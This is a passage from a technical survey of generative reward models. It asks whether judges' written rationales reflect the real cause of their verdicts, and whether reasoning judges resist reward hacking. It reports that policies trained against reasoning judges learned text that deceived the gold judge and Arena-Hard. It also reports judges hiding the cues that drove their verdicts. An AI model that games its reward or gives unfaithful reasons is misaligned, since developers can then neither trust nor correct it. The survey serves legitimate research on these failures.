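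$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

Here $K$ is the number of items in a reference list of relevant differences and criteria, and $s_{ij}$ is the score, from 0 to 1, that another language model gives for how well the judge's claim $i$ matches reference item $j$. A wrong verdict always gets 0. If the judge reaches the correct verdict and matches two of four reference items, with scores of 1 and 0.6, it gets 0.4.

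Two rules prevent easy ways to gain reward. Each claim can match only one reference item, so a vague remark cannot count several times. Credit also goes to at most as many claims as there are reference items, starting from the top of the judge's list. When Chen and colleagues removed this limit, the average number of differences per pair rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

They also compared different rewards for the 8-billion-parameter version. The last column gives the rate of correct verdicts that had no evidence matching the reference list. All figures are percentages.

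| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdict, unmatched evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Then reward for the verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Then rewards for verdict and evidence added together | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
| Then the full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge better on RewardBench but worse on RM-Bench, which deliberately uses style as a distraction. Chen and colleagues explain that the judge learned to rely on superficial cues and then wrote criteria to justify them. The changes are small, at 1.2 and 1.7 points, and the table has no error bars, but the rise in unmatched evidence also fits this explanation. Writing a rationale therefore does not by itself prevent a judge from learning new biases during training.

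RIGHTDIFF already had most of its advantage on RM-Bench after imitation, when it scored 73.5%. Only one of the seven other generative models scored higher. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the large Qwen model that wrote the examples. The main results do not include a scalar model trained on the same 109,000 pairs, which would help to show how much the written comparison adds.

Chen and colleagues then used RIGHTDIFF to choose training pairs for a chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and claim the results show resistance to length bias. The chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 47.1%. After a statistical adjustment for length, it rose from 36.2% to 42.5%, so a little under half of the gain remained. With a scalar model from Skywork instead, the win rate rose by 11.3 points before the adjustment and 5.3 after it, so almost the same share of the gain remained. RIGHTDIFF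 produced the better chatbot, but these figures do not show that its gains depended less on length.

### Adding reasons to the preference data

An earlier approach added written reasons directly to the data used to train a policy. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, asked a language model to explain why the chosen response in each pair was better. They then trained chatbots with DPO and an extra term for predicting the explanation $e$:

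$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi(e\mid x, y_c \succ y_r)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanation. The explanations affect the resulting chatbot only through training, and it does not write a rationale when it answers a question.

The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct and up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The new chatbot's responses were on average 82% shorter than those of the ordinary DPO chatbot after training on Orca, a set of general instructions, and 37% shorter after training on UltraFeedback. With enough training data from either dataset, GPT-4o chose the new chatbot's answers over the DPO chatbot's more than 60% of the time. The new chatbot was also slightly more accurate on the factual questions of TriviaQA, by 0.8 points after training on Orca and 1.6 after UltraFeedback.

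Just and colleagues describe the shorter responses as a reduction in verbosity bias, but the explanations may have introduced a new preference for brevity, since responses became much shorter when the explanations mentioned conciseness. In Orca, the chosen responses averaged 784 characters and the rejected ones 978, so a simple skew toward length in the labels does not explain the ordinary DPO chatbot's long answers. Showing that the explanations removed a bias would require a comparison with what people prefer at each length.

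The content of the explanations clearly mattered, and training on bad ones can make a chatbot worse. When the team assigned explanations to the wrong pairs, the resulting chatbot won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original explanations. When they reversed the meaning of the explanations, the resulting chatbot won 10%.

Just and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why rationales reduce the amount of data needed. It assumes that the rationale is highly informative about the label and contains little else. A rationale that only names the better response meets this condition perfectly, so the theorem does not show that useful reasons reduce bias. The theorem also concerns a model that receives the rationale as input when it predicts the preference, whereas a chatbot in use receives no rationale.

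More recent work uses reasons to train the reward model itself. *R-Align* (2026) checks a judge's rationale against a reference explanation, because a judge can choose the better response for the wrong reason, such as its bullet points rather than its empathy. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turns the short justifications from HelpSteer3's annotators into checklists and rewards a judge for giving the same reasons. It reports consistent gains over outcome-only training, especially on code.

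## Do the rationales show why the model chose as it did?

Rationales often do not show why the model chose as it did. Judges regularly pick the better response but give reasons that miss what made it better. Prompted judges also change their verdicts in response to irrelevant labels but seldom mention them. Rewarding a judge for good reasons as well as correct verdicts brings its reasons closer to those that people give, but does not prove that the reasons produced the verdict.

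### Plausible, human-like and faithful rationales

A rationale is *plausible* if a reader would find it a sensible argument for the verdict. It *matches human reasons* if it contains the reasons that people gave for the same choice. It is *faithful* if it states what led the model to its verdict.

Suppose a judge picks a response because it is longer, then writes that the other response contains a coding error. If the error is real and annotators noticed it too, the rationale is plausible and matches human reasons, but it is unfaithful. The rationale "I picked this one because it is longer" would have been faithful but a poor argument.

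Whether a rationale is faithful depends on both how the judge gets from the responses to the rationale and how it gets from the rationale to the verdict. If a judge calls longer responses "more thorough" and prefers them for that reason, its verdicts are based on its rationales, but readers don't learn that length prompted the praise. Each of the common tests covers only part of the problem.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
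|---|---|---|
| A person or model grades the rationale | Whether it is plausible | Whether it drove the verdict |
| Compare the rationale with annotators' reasons | Whether it matches human reasons | Whether it drove the verdict |
| Add an irrelevant cue and look for it in the rationale | Whether the rationale omits a known cause | Any cause other than that cue |
| Edit or replace the rationale | Whether the verdict depends on it | What in the responses led to the rationale |

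### Con-J's reasons grew more correct but less consistent

Ye and colleagues compared versions of Con-J trained on 2,000 to 50,000 pairs of judgements. GPT-4o graded each rationale from 1 to 5 for correctness and from 1 to 3 for consistency with Con-J's verdict. With more training, the verdicts became more accurate and the rationales more correct, but the rationales became less consistent with the verdicts.

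One example is a mathematics problem about soldiers who have to build a 2,000-metre line. They average 350 metres a day for three days, and the task is to find the daily average they need over the last two. One answer gives the remaining distance as 1,400 metres instead of 950, and so gives a daily average of 700 metres. The other gives the correct average, 475 metres.

Con-J picked the correct answer, but its rationale described the wrong answer as "straightforward and accurate" and praised the right one for a slightly simpler expression and a correct result. The rationale did not mention the subtraction error, which is the only difference that matters. GPT-4o scored the rationale 2 for correctness and 1, the lowest possible score, for consistency.

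Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the reasons because the preference labels supervise only the verdict. The mismatch is also evidence that the rationales are not faithful, because if a rationale favours neither answer and the verdict still picks the right one, something other than the stated reasons must have determined the verdict. High consistency between rationales and verdicts would not prove that the rationales are faithful, since a model can lean toward a verdict before it writes an argument that supports it.

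The correctness grades are less certain than the consistency grades. To grade consistency, GPT-4o only had to compare the rationale with the verdict, but to grade correctness it had to check the rationale itself, and language models are unreliable at doing this on their own. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, researchers labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed and asked language models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 73% of the critiques when it assessed them directly, and on 92% when it compared their main points with a human critique. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which GPT-4o's own preference contradicted the preference label.

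### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A judge comparing two responses has only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time. Training that rewards only the correct verdict therefore also rewards whatever reasons came with a lucky guess. A correct numerical answer to a mathematics problem is much better evidence of sound reasoning, because a guess is almost never right.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning on a set of mathematics problems. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, however, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with critiques that did not closely match the ones human annotators wrote, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. The paper calls all these critiques flawed, which is too strong, because a critique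 can be sound and still differ from what the annotators wrote.

*R-Align* defines *spurious correctness* as the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive points of a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, this share was 11.7% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 40.0% for Qwen3-14B and 59.0% for the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model. The last two had almost equal verdict accuracy, at 74.1% and 74.7%.

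The paper concludes that extended reasoning reduces spurious correctness. The results for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model fit that conclusion, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had more spurious correctness with reasoning than without it on all three test sets.

The HelpSteer3 results are the most informative because their reference explanations came from human comments, which Gemini 3 Pro merged into one text. For the other two test sets, Gemini 3 Pro was shown which response had won and wrote the explanation itself. Those references justify a known result, so a rationale that agrees with them is weak evidence that it gives the reason for the human choice. Gemini 3 Pro also did the grading, so its own very low rate of 5.6% on HelpSteer3 is hard to compare with the others.

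### Matching the reasons one by one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces a finer measure called *rationale consistency*. The team used GPT-5 to split the HelpSteer3 annotators' justifications into single, specific points and drop vague remarks and repetitions. The test set has 1,000 comparisons from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, with an average of 4.4 human reasons each.

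A judge has to list five reasons, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. Another language model then compares every human reason $i$ with every reason $j$ from the judge and gives each pair a score $s_{ij}$ from 0 to 1. A remark that one response is "illogical" scores 0 unless it locates the problem. The team then finds the best one-to-one matching $\pi$, in which each reason appears at most once, and averages the share of human reasons recovered over $N$ comparisons:

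$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here $|H_k|$ is the number of human reasons for comparison $k$. As in RIGHTDIFF's reward, the one-to-one rule stops one broad complaint from earning credit several times.

In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a limit of 100, which the annotators read as 100 characters. They preferred response B, noting that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, but that B left out the requested idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B. o3 checked the lengths, identified the missing name and made three of the annotators' four points. o3-mini made none of them. It praised B's emojis, clear labels and "Under 100 Characters" heading without checking whether the advertisements met that limit.

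The same gap appeared across the whole test of 19 recent models. For example, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

These scores hardly depend on which model does the matching. Qwen Plus and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical results ($R^2 = 0.983$). The ranking of judges also stayed similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

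The score measures how many of the human reasons the judge found, so a score of 40% does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons are wrong. The rules also keep the score down, because the judge may list only five reasons and some comparisons have six or seven human ones. Each checklist also draws on several annotators, and a single person would probably miss some of the others' points. The team tested only models, so there is no human score for comparison.

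GPT-5 was also instructed to keep only faults when building the checklists, so a judge that correctly praises a strength gets no credit unless the strength corresponds to a listed fault. Some of the listed faults belong to the winning response, such as B's failure to mention playing in advance. Identifying that fault shows that o3 read carefully, but it cannot explain why o3 preferred B.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

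The Qwen team then trained judges on both verdicts and reasons. For the reasons, they used *average precision*, which gives more credit for human reasons that appear early in the judge's list:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's reason number $k$ matches a human reason and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge matches two of them. If the matches are first and third on its list, the reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4$, or 0.42. If they are fourth and fifth, it is $(1/4 + 2/5)/4$, or 0.16. Reasons after the last match do not lower the reward, so the formula does not discourage a judge from adding false claims at the end.

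The full reward is this number multiplied by the verdict reward, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The team compared training with this reward to outcome-only training, using the same data and algorithm. The JudgeBench results in the table are for the larger of their two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing | JudgeBench accuracy |
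|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 | 17.8% | – |
| Verdict only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62.0% | 75.7% |
| Verdict and reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.05% | 82.0% |

Outcome-only training made the judge better at picking the preferred response but made its reasons worse. The judge stopped citing evidence and wrote more general remarks, such as that one response was "more detailed". The team attributes this to the effort of checking details, which adds little reward when the judge can do almost as well by using a simpler cue. During training, the two judges received nearly identical rewards for their verdicts, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the decline.

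The improvement on JudgeBench is good evidence that training on reasons helped the judge itself, because JudgeBench tests correctness and a judge cannot do well on it just by imitating the annotators' writing style. The smaller model, Qwen3-14B, improved from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. Both models also improved on RM-Bench, but by only two or three points.

The improvement in the reasons is less general. Rationale consistency rose by 0.12 on HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training reasons, but by only 0.01 on creative writing. The judge may therefore have learned largely what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to notice. One-sided praise nearly disappeared partly because the checklists contain only faults and so give no credit for praise. The checklists do not explain the rise to 62% under outcome-only training, which did not use them.

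Whether outcome-only training makes rationales worse may depend on the model. In *R-Align*, this training raised spurious correctness in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge by 7 to 9 points on all three test sets. In an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rate fell by about 1 point on HelpSteer3 and rose by 1 to 2 points on the other two. R-Align's own training method rewards the judge only when its verdict is correct and a grader accepts its rationale. This method lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's rate on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 29.2%.

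### Why a reward for reasons alone failed

The Qwen team also tried rewarding only the rationale, and the judge then produced verdicts that contradicted it. Because this reward ignored the verdict, training did not encourage the judge to make its verdict follow from its rationale. The judge could list all of response A's faults, pick A and still receive full reward.

Multiplying the two rewards solves this problem only indirectly. A contradictory judgement now earns nothing if its verdict is wrong, but the reward doesn't check that the verdict follows from the reasons. Matching human reasons therefore doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful. A judge could pick a response because it is longer, list the faults that annotators usually mention, and still receive a high reward whenever the verdict and the faults both happened to be right.

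*Judging the Justification* adds a check that the reasons support the verdict. Its method, DECERT, gives each criterion a weight. For code, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. It then assumes that every criterion the rationale leaves out favours the losing response. If a judge shows only that A is more correct, A's worst-case margin is $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$, so the rationale does not guarantee a win for A. If the judge also shows that A follows the instructions better, the margin is at least $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$, and the verdict for A holds whichever response is more complete or clearer.

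DECERT combines this check with checks on whether the claims are true and cover the important differences. When several sampled judgements reach the same correct verdict, it trains the judge to prefer the best-argued over the worst-argued. The share of reasons whose conclusion did not follow from their premises fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. The judge's reasons also moved closer to those of HelpSteer3's annotators, although the training used no human reasons. The judge's average precision rose from 0.21 to 0.26.

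DECERT's score depends on other language models to find the important issues and check the claims, so their mistakes can affect it. The score measures the logic of the written argument, but a judge could reach its verdict in some other way and write a sound argument for it afterwards.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls correct verdicts with incorrect reasons "deceptive alignment", but in the AI safety literature it cites, the term usually means that a model has different goals from its developers and behaves well in training so that it can pursue those goals later. A judge that relies on emojis because this often gives the right answer has learned a shortcut. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini or the trained judges behaved well in order to pursue different goals later.

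### Adding a cue and looking for it in the rationale

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by adding a cue that should not affect the judge's verdict. If the cue changes the verdict but does not appear in the rationale, the rationale has left out a cause.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six prompted judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. They added a false label to each response, such as a statement that it was written in 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels within each pair. The shift is the change in how often a judge picks the first response after the swap. For example, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 percentage points. The table gives results for five of the judges.

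| Judge | Shift, factual answers (points) | Mentions the date | Shift, stories (points) | Mentions the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date. Labels about who wrote a response, such as a human or a language model, had smaller effects in the published examples, and judges mentioned them at most 2% of the time. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash never mentioned labels about date or authorship.

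Judges were still influenced by the date when their rationales mentioned it. Gemma's and Qwen's rationales for choosing between factual answers often mentioned the date, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. Some of this shift may be sensible, because an answer from 1950 could be out of date, but that reason hardly applies to stories.

The experiment's figures are weaker evidence about generative reward models than they appear. The model was prompted to give the selected response first and a short reason second, the reverse of Con-J's order, so the written reason could not have influenced the verdict. The results show that a short justification written after the verdict is a poor record of its causes, but not how often a rationale written before the verdict would leave out the same cue.

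Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did compare different orders. They tested five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) on pairs of summaries that one language model had written as paraphrases of each other. They labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarisation program, then compared the results with those from unlabelled summaries.

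The false labels could change a judge's explanation even when its verdict stayed the same. In such cases, about 43% of the explanations from Mistral-7B and 25 to 35% of those from Llama-3.1-8B were closer in wording to the description that the label favoured. For the other three judges, the figure was at most 10%. These figures come from an automatic comparison of wording, so they are only a rough guide to what the explanations meant.

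Tapwal and colleagues then padded one summary with repetitive text and tried three ways of judging. When the judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation, the padding moved 4 to 11% of verdicts toward the longer summary. When the prompt also listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria, the padding moved 9 to 14%. When the judge first had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone, the padding moved at most 2%.

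This suggests that collecting evidence before choosing helps, while a list of criteria can give the judge more ways to justify a bias. But the published prompt with criteria still asked for the verdict before the explanation, so it did not properly test reasoning by criteria. The judges that took notes first also declared 82 to 94% of the near-identical pairs a tie, while those giving an immediate verdict almost never declared one. A judge that usually declares a tie has less opportunity to favour the padded text, but a reward model that has to rank responses cannot rely on ties. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

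### Changing the evidence or the rationale

*Judging the Justification* tests whether a judge's rationale depends on the responses being judged. The researchers edited one response in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important point, for example by removing a fault, and checked whether the judge updated what it wrote about that point. The Llama judge did so in 64.5% of cases before DECERT training and 88.9% after. For Qwen, the rate rose from 87.2% to 93.4%. The trained judges are therefore less likely to repeat a stock complaint that no longer applies. As the paper acknowledges, this does not show that the rationales reflect how the model reached its decision.

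To test whether a rationale affects the verdict, researchers have to change the rationale. The clearest recent experiments did this outside reward modelling. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing words in any order, to check factual claims. The researchers held a wrong verdict in place and let the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the model wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In 37%, it defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% it invented facts.

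When the researchers gave the model one of these corrupted justifications and had it fill in only the verdict, the verdict depended strongly on the justification. In ordinary use, however, the model settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before it had written most of the justification. A supplied justification can therefore affect the verdict even if the model normally reaches its verdict without one.

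*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted wrong rationales into a model that chooses between two actions in simulated household tasks. The original model followed the wrong rationale in 81.75% of 400 cases. After training to compare good and bad actions, it did so in 28.25%. When the trained model could not write a rationale, its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75%, so the rationale had some effect on its choices.

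These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of faithfulness. A faithful judge's verdict must depend on its written rationale, but that dependence is not always desirable. If a judge follows every rationale, anyone who can influence the rationale can control the verdict. Ignoring a bad rationale makes the judge more accurate, but it must then be using information that the rationale does not contain.

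An edit to a model's reasoning can also have too little effect because of how the edit was made. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models in scenarios where they might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences that the researchers had written or copied from another context had almost no effect on the outcome. When the researchers had the model generate new sentences at the same point, the rate of blackmail or reporting fell by as much as 100%. Models may correct for inserted sentences that don't fit. A judge that keeps its verdict after an edit may therefore still depend on the reasons it generates itself.

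*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined judges' internal states by running each judge on the same pair of answers in both orders and copying its state at the point of decision from one run into the other, one layer at a time. For 39 of 41 judges, it found a layer at which this changed the verdict for most pairs, and it recorded the earliest one. This method locates where in the network the verdict becomes fixed, but does not by itself show whether the deciding information came from the rationale or directly from the responses.

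### Would rationales help people catch mistakes?

A rationale could help a reader find the fault in a verdict, or persuade them to accept one they would otherwise have questioned. To tell which happens, researchers would have to ask people to accept or reject a judge's verdicts with and without its rationales, and report the results separately for right and wrong verdicts.

Readers' overall accuracy would be misleading. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and a reader working alone is right 70%. If the rationales persuade the reader to accept every verdict, the reader's accuracy rises to 80%, but the reader no longer catches any of the judge's mistakes.

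None of the studies of rationales above ran this experiment with people. In the closest test, Ye and colleagues gave rationales to a weaker language model, the chatbot they had trained Con-J from. It judged more accurately with rationales from the trained versions of Con-J, and rationales from GPT-4o helped about as much as those from the best version. But the chatbot may have just adopted the preference each rationale implied, like the reader who accepts every verdict. Ye and colleagues hoped that people could use the rationales to spot Con-J's errors, but this remains untested.

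Whether a reader can catch a mistake from the rationale likely depends on the kind of mistake. Con-J called 700 metres an accurate answer, and a reader who did the subtraction could see that it was wrong. But when GPT-4o preferred an answer because of a date and praised its clarity instead, a reader could check every claim in the rationale and find nothing wrong. Finding an omitted cause requires counterfactual pairs, which researchers can also use on a scalar model, as they did in the automated searches for biases.

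### Scores for separate attributes

A reward model can also be made more transparent without any written reasons, by giving each response several scores and combining them:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for attribute $k$, such as correctness or clarity, and $w_k$ is its weight. ArmoRM, the scalar model that outscored RIGHTDIFF on RewardBench, is one such model.

Suppose response A scores 4 for correctness, 4 for following instructions, 3 for completeness and 3 for clarity, while response B scores 3, 4, 5 and 5. With DECERT's weights for code, A's total is 3.65 and B's is 3.95. B loses 0.40 points on correctness but gains 0.40 on completeness and 0.30 on clarity. A developer can see that B won because of completeness and clarity despite being less correct, and can raise the weight on correctness if that is the wrong result.

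This breakdown is faithful because the attribute scores determine the total by simple arithmetic, whereas a written rationale may not reflect how the model chose. But the breakdown doesn't explain the attribute scores themselves. The model may have scored B's completeness at 5 because B is long, for example. A written rationale at least has to include a claim about the response that someone can check. Developers could combine the two by asking for quoted evidence for each attribute score, much as Tapwal and colleagues did with their note-taking judges, but they would still need to test whether irrelevant cues affect the notes.

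## Are reward models that write rationales harder to exploit in training?

The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, judges that reasoned before scoring trained policies that a much larger model rated highly, while judges that wrote only a score did not. But the highly rated policies had learned to deceive the larger model too. In a study on creative writing, judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test but usually trained worse policies. Neither study included a scalar reward model, so they don't show whether reward models that write rationales are harder to exploit than scalar ones.

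### Why a fixed test cannot settle the question

*Think-RM* (2025) gives the usual argument for generative reward models. Scalar models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss often overfit to patterns in their data, which leads to reward hacking. Generative models make more use of knowledge acquired before reward-model training and generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had shown the advantages of reasoning judges on fixed tests such as RewardBench, but had not systematically examined what happens when a policy is trained against them.

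A fixed test measures how often a judge is wrong about responses collected in advance. A policy in training keeps producing new responses and moves toward the ones the judge overrates, and the test may contain none of them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) notes a similar risk with best-of-N as the number of sampled responses grows.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses exploits a fault in the judge. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on 738 examples. A test of that size has about a 7% chance of including such a response, and one error would hardly change the result. Their longest training runs produced more than a million responses, so over 100 would exploit the fault even if such responses never became more common.

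Training makes responses that benefit from the fault more common. If the fault adds 4 points to their scores and the drift penalty is $\beta = 0.4$, they go from one in 10,000 responses before training to more than two thirds of the optimal policy's output.

Random errors are less dangerous. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that optimising against these models resembles using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a normal distribution.

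In a simple case, a response's score is its quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise and the quality have equal variance, half of any gain in score is, on average, a gain in quality. More optimisation then keeps improving quality, though by less than the score rises. A fixed test can measure this kind of noise well, but it is poor at finding the rare, large faults that a policy can amplify.

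### Reasoning judges in policy training

Liu and colleagues used the gold-model method from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b standing in for human judges. This gold judge scored responses from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores from about 164,000 examples. *Score-only judges* learned to give the score without reasoning first. *Reasoning judges* learned to imitate both the gold judge's reasoning and its score, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

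The team trained three chatbots (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold judge scored each chatbot's responses to 1,000 prompts not used in training.

The two kinds of judge performed similarly on the fixed test. The score-only judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. A developer who relied on this test would have picked the score-only judge over the smaller reasoning judge.

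Policy training reversed that order. Nearly all the policies eventually received close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. But when policies were trained against score-only judges of any size, their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell sharply. With larger score-only judges, the peak was higher and the fall came later. Adding a drift penalty when training a Llama policy against the largest score-only judge did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths tested.

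The policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge, with gains that were slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The team read the responses and found that these policies had learned to produce text that deceived the gold judge and other language-model judges.

The deception worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses a language model, here GPT-4.1, to compare a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The two Qwen policies did not do as well there. The gold judge's instructions already required very low scores for responses crafted to win high ones, and the team's attempts to strengthen these instructions failed.

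### Faults that the gold judge shares

Both kinds of judge therefore led to reward hacking. The gold judge noticed it when the policy had trained against a score-only judge, but not when it had trained against a large enough reasoning judge. A simple decomposition helps to explain the difference:

$$r = q + s + u, \qquad g = q + s$$

Here $r$ is the score from the judge used in training, $g$ is the gold judge's score and $q$ is the response's true quality. The term $s$ is the undeserved credit that both judges give, and $u$ is the undeserved credit that only the training judge gives.

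A policy can raise its reward by increasing any of the three terms. If $u$ grows while $q$ falls, the reward rises and the gold score drops, as happened with the score-only judges. If $s$ grows, both scores rise, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a real improvement. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning should reduce $u$, because the small judge learns to assess responses more like the gold judge does. But the small judge can also learn the gold judge's faults, which increases $s$.

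Liu and colleagues' result is thus good evidence that a small judge can remain a better copy of a large judge under heavy optimisation if it learns the large judge's reasoning. This would be useful to a developer whose reliable judge was too expensive to run on every response. In this experiment, the large judge was not reliable enough for a better copy of it to lead to better responses.

### Which part of the training mattered

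Several follow-up experiments changed one part of the reasoning judges' training at a time or gave score-only judges extra help. The table compares each judge's result on the fixed test with what happened in policy training. "Effort" is the length of the gold judge's reasoning that the small judge learned to imitate.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Did gold scores keep rising with the reward? |
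|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14B | 87.8 | No |
| Score only with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | No |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 4B | 85.1 | No |
| Reasoning, reinforcement learning only, 8B | 86.0 | No |
| Reasoning, low effort, 8B | 79.9 | No |
| Reasoning, medium effort, 8B | 86.0 | In part |
| Reasoning, high effort, 4B | 85.9 | Yes |
| Reasoning, high effort, 8B | 89.3 | Yes |

Reasoning judges did not prevent reward hacking when the team skipped the imitation stage and trained them only on how close their scores were to the gold judge's. Policies trained against these judges soon hacked the reward in the same way as those trained against score-only judges. On the fixed test, the 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the gold judge almost as often as the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning, so the test gave little indication of the hacking.

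Giving a score-only judge rubrics did not make up for its lack of reasoning. The gold judge wrote criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge used them both during its own training and when training the policies. This gave it the highest agreement in the table, but the policies still exploited it. The rubrics were based only on the prompt, so they could not account for an unusual kind of response. A judge that reasons about each response has at least a chance to detect one.

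Policies were better when the judge reasoned at greater length. The judges wrote an average of 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Policies trained against the low-effort judge had the most severe reward hacking, and those trained against the medium-effort judge were better, especially the ones based on Qwen2.5. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with roughly 165,000 for the other two, which may explain part of its weakness but does not explain the gap between medium and high effort.

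The reasoning judge's size also mattered, as policies exploited it when it had only 1.7 billion parameters. Their gold scores rose and then fell, though they peaked higher and fell less than with a score-only judge of the same size. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had not been trained on the gold judge's scores quickly gave high rewards but improved the policies only slightly.

The team also trained 8-billion-parameter judges to compare two responses at a time. A response's reward was the share of the prompt's other responses that it beat. The reasoning version matched the gold judge's choices 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the version without reasoning. Training policies against these judges gave the same pattern as before and took about six times as long. The Llama policy trained against the reasoning version again relied on deception, and scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's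 difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

The judges in these experiments differed in how much information they were trained on, as well as in whether they reasoned. A score-only judge learned from one digit for each response, while a high-effort reasoning judge also learned from about a thousand tokens of the gold judge's thinking. The judges trained by reinforcement learning alone failed, which suggests that this extra information explains much of the reasoning judge's advantage.

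The score-only judges wrote a digit using the same output layer as the reasoning judges, and none of the judges had a reward head. Sharing an output layer makes the study a cleaner test of reasoning, but without a reward head, the score-only judges cannot be treated as scalar reward models.

### When judges without reasoning trained better policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite in creative writing. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, labeled by which story got more votes. The judge picked the story with more votes in 79% of held-out pairs and, unlike gpt-oss-120b, gave its verdict without reasoning.

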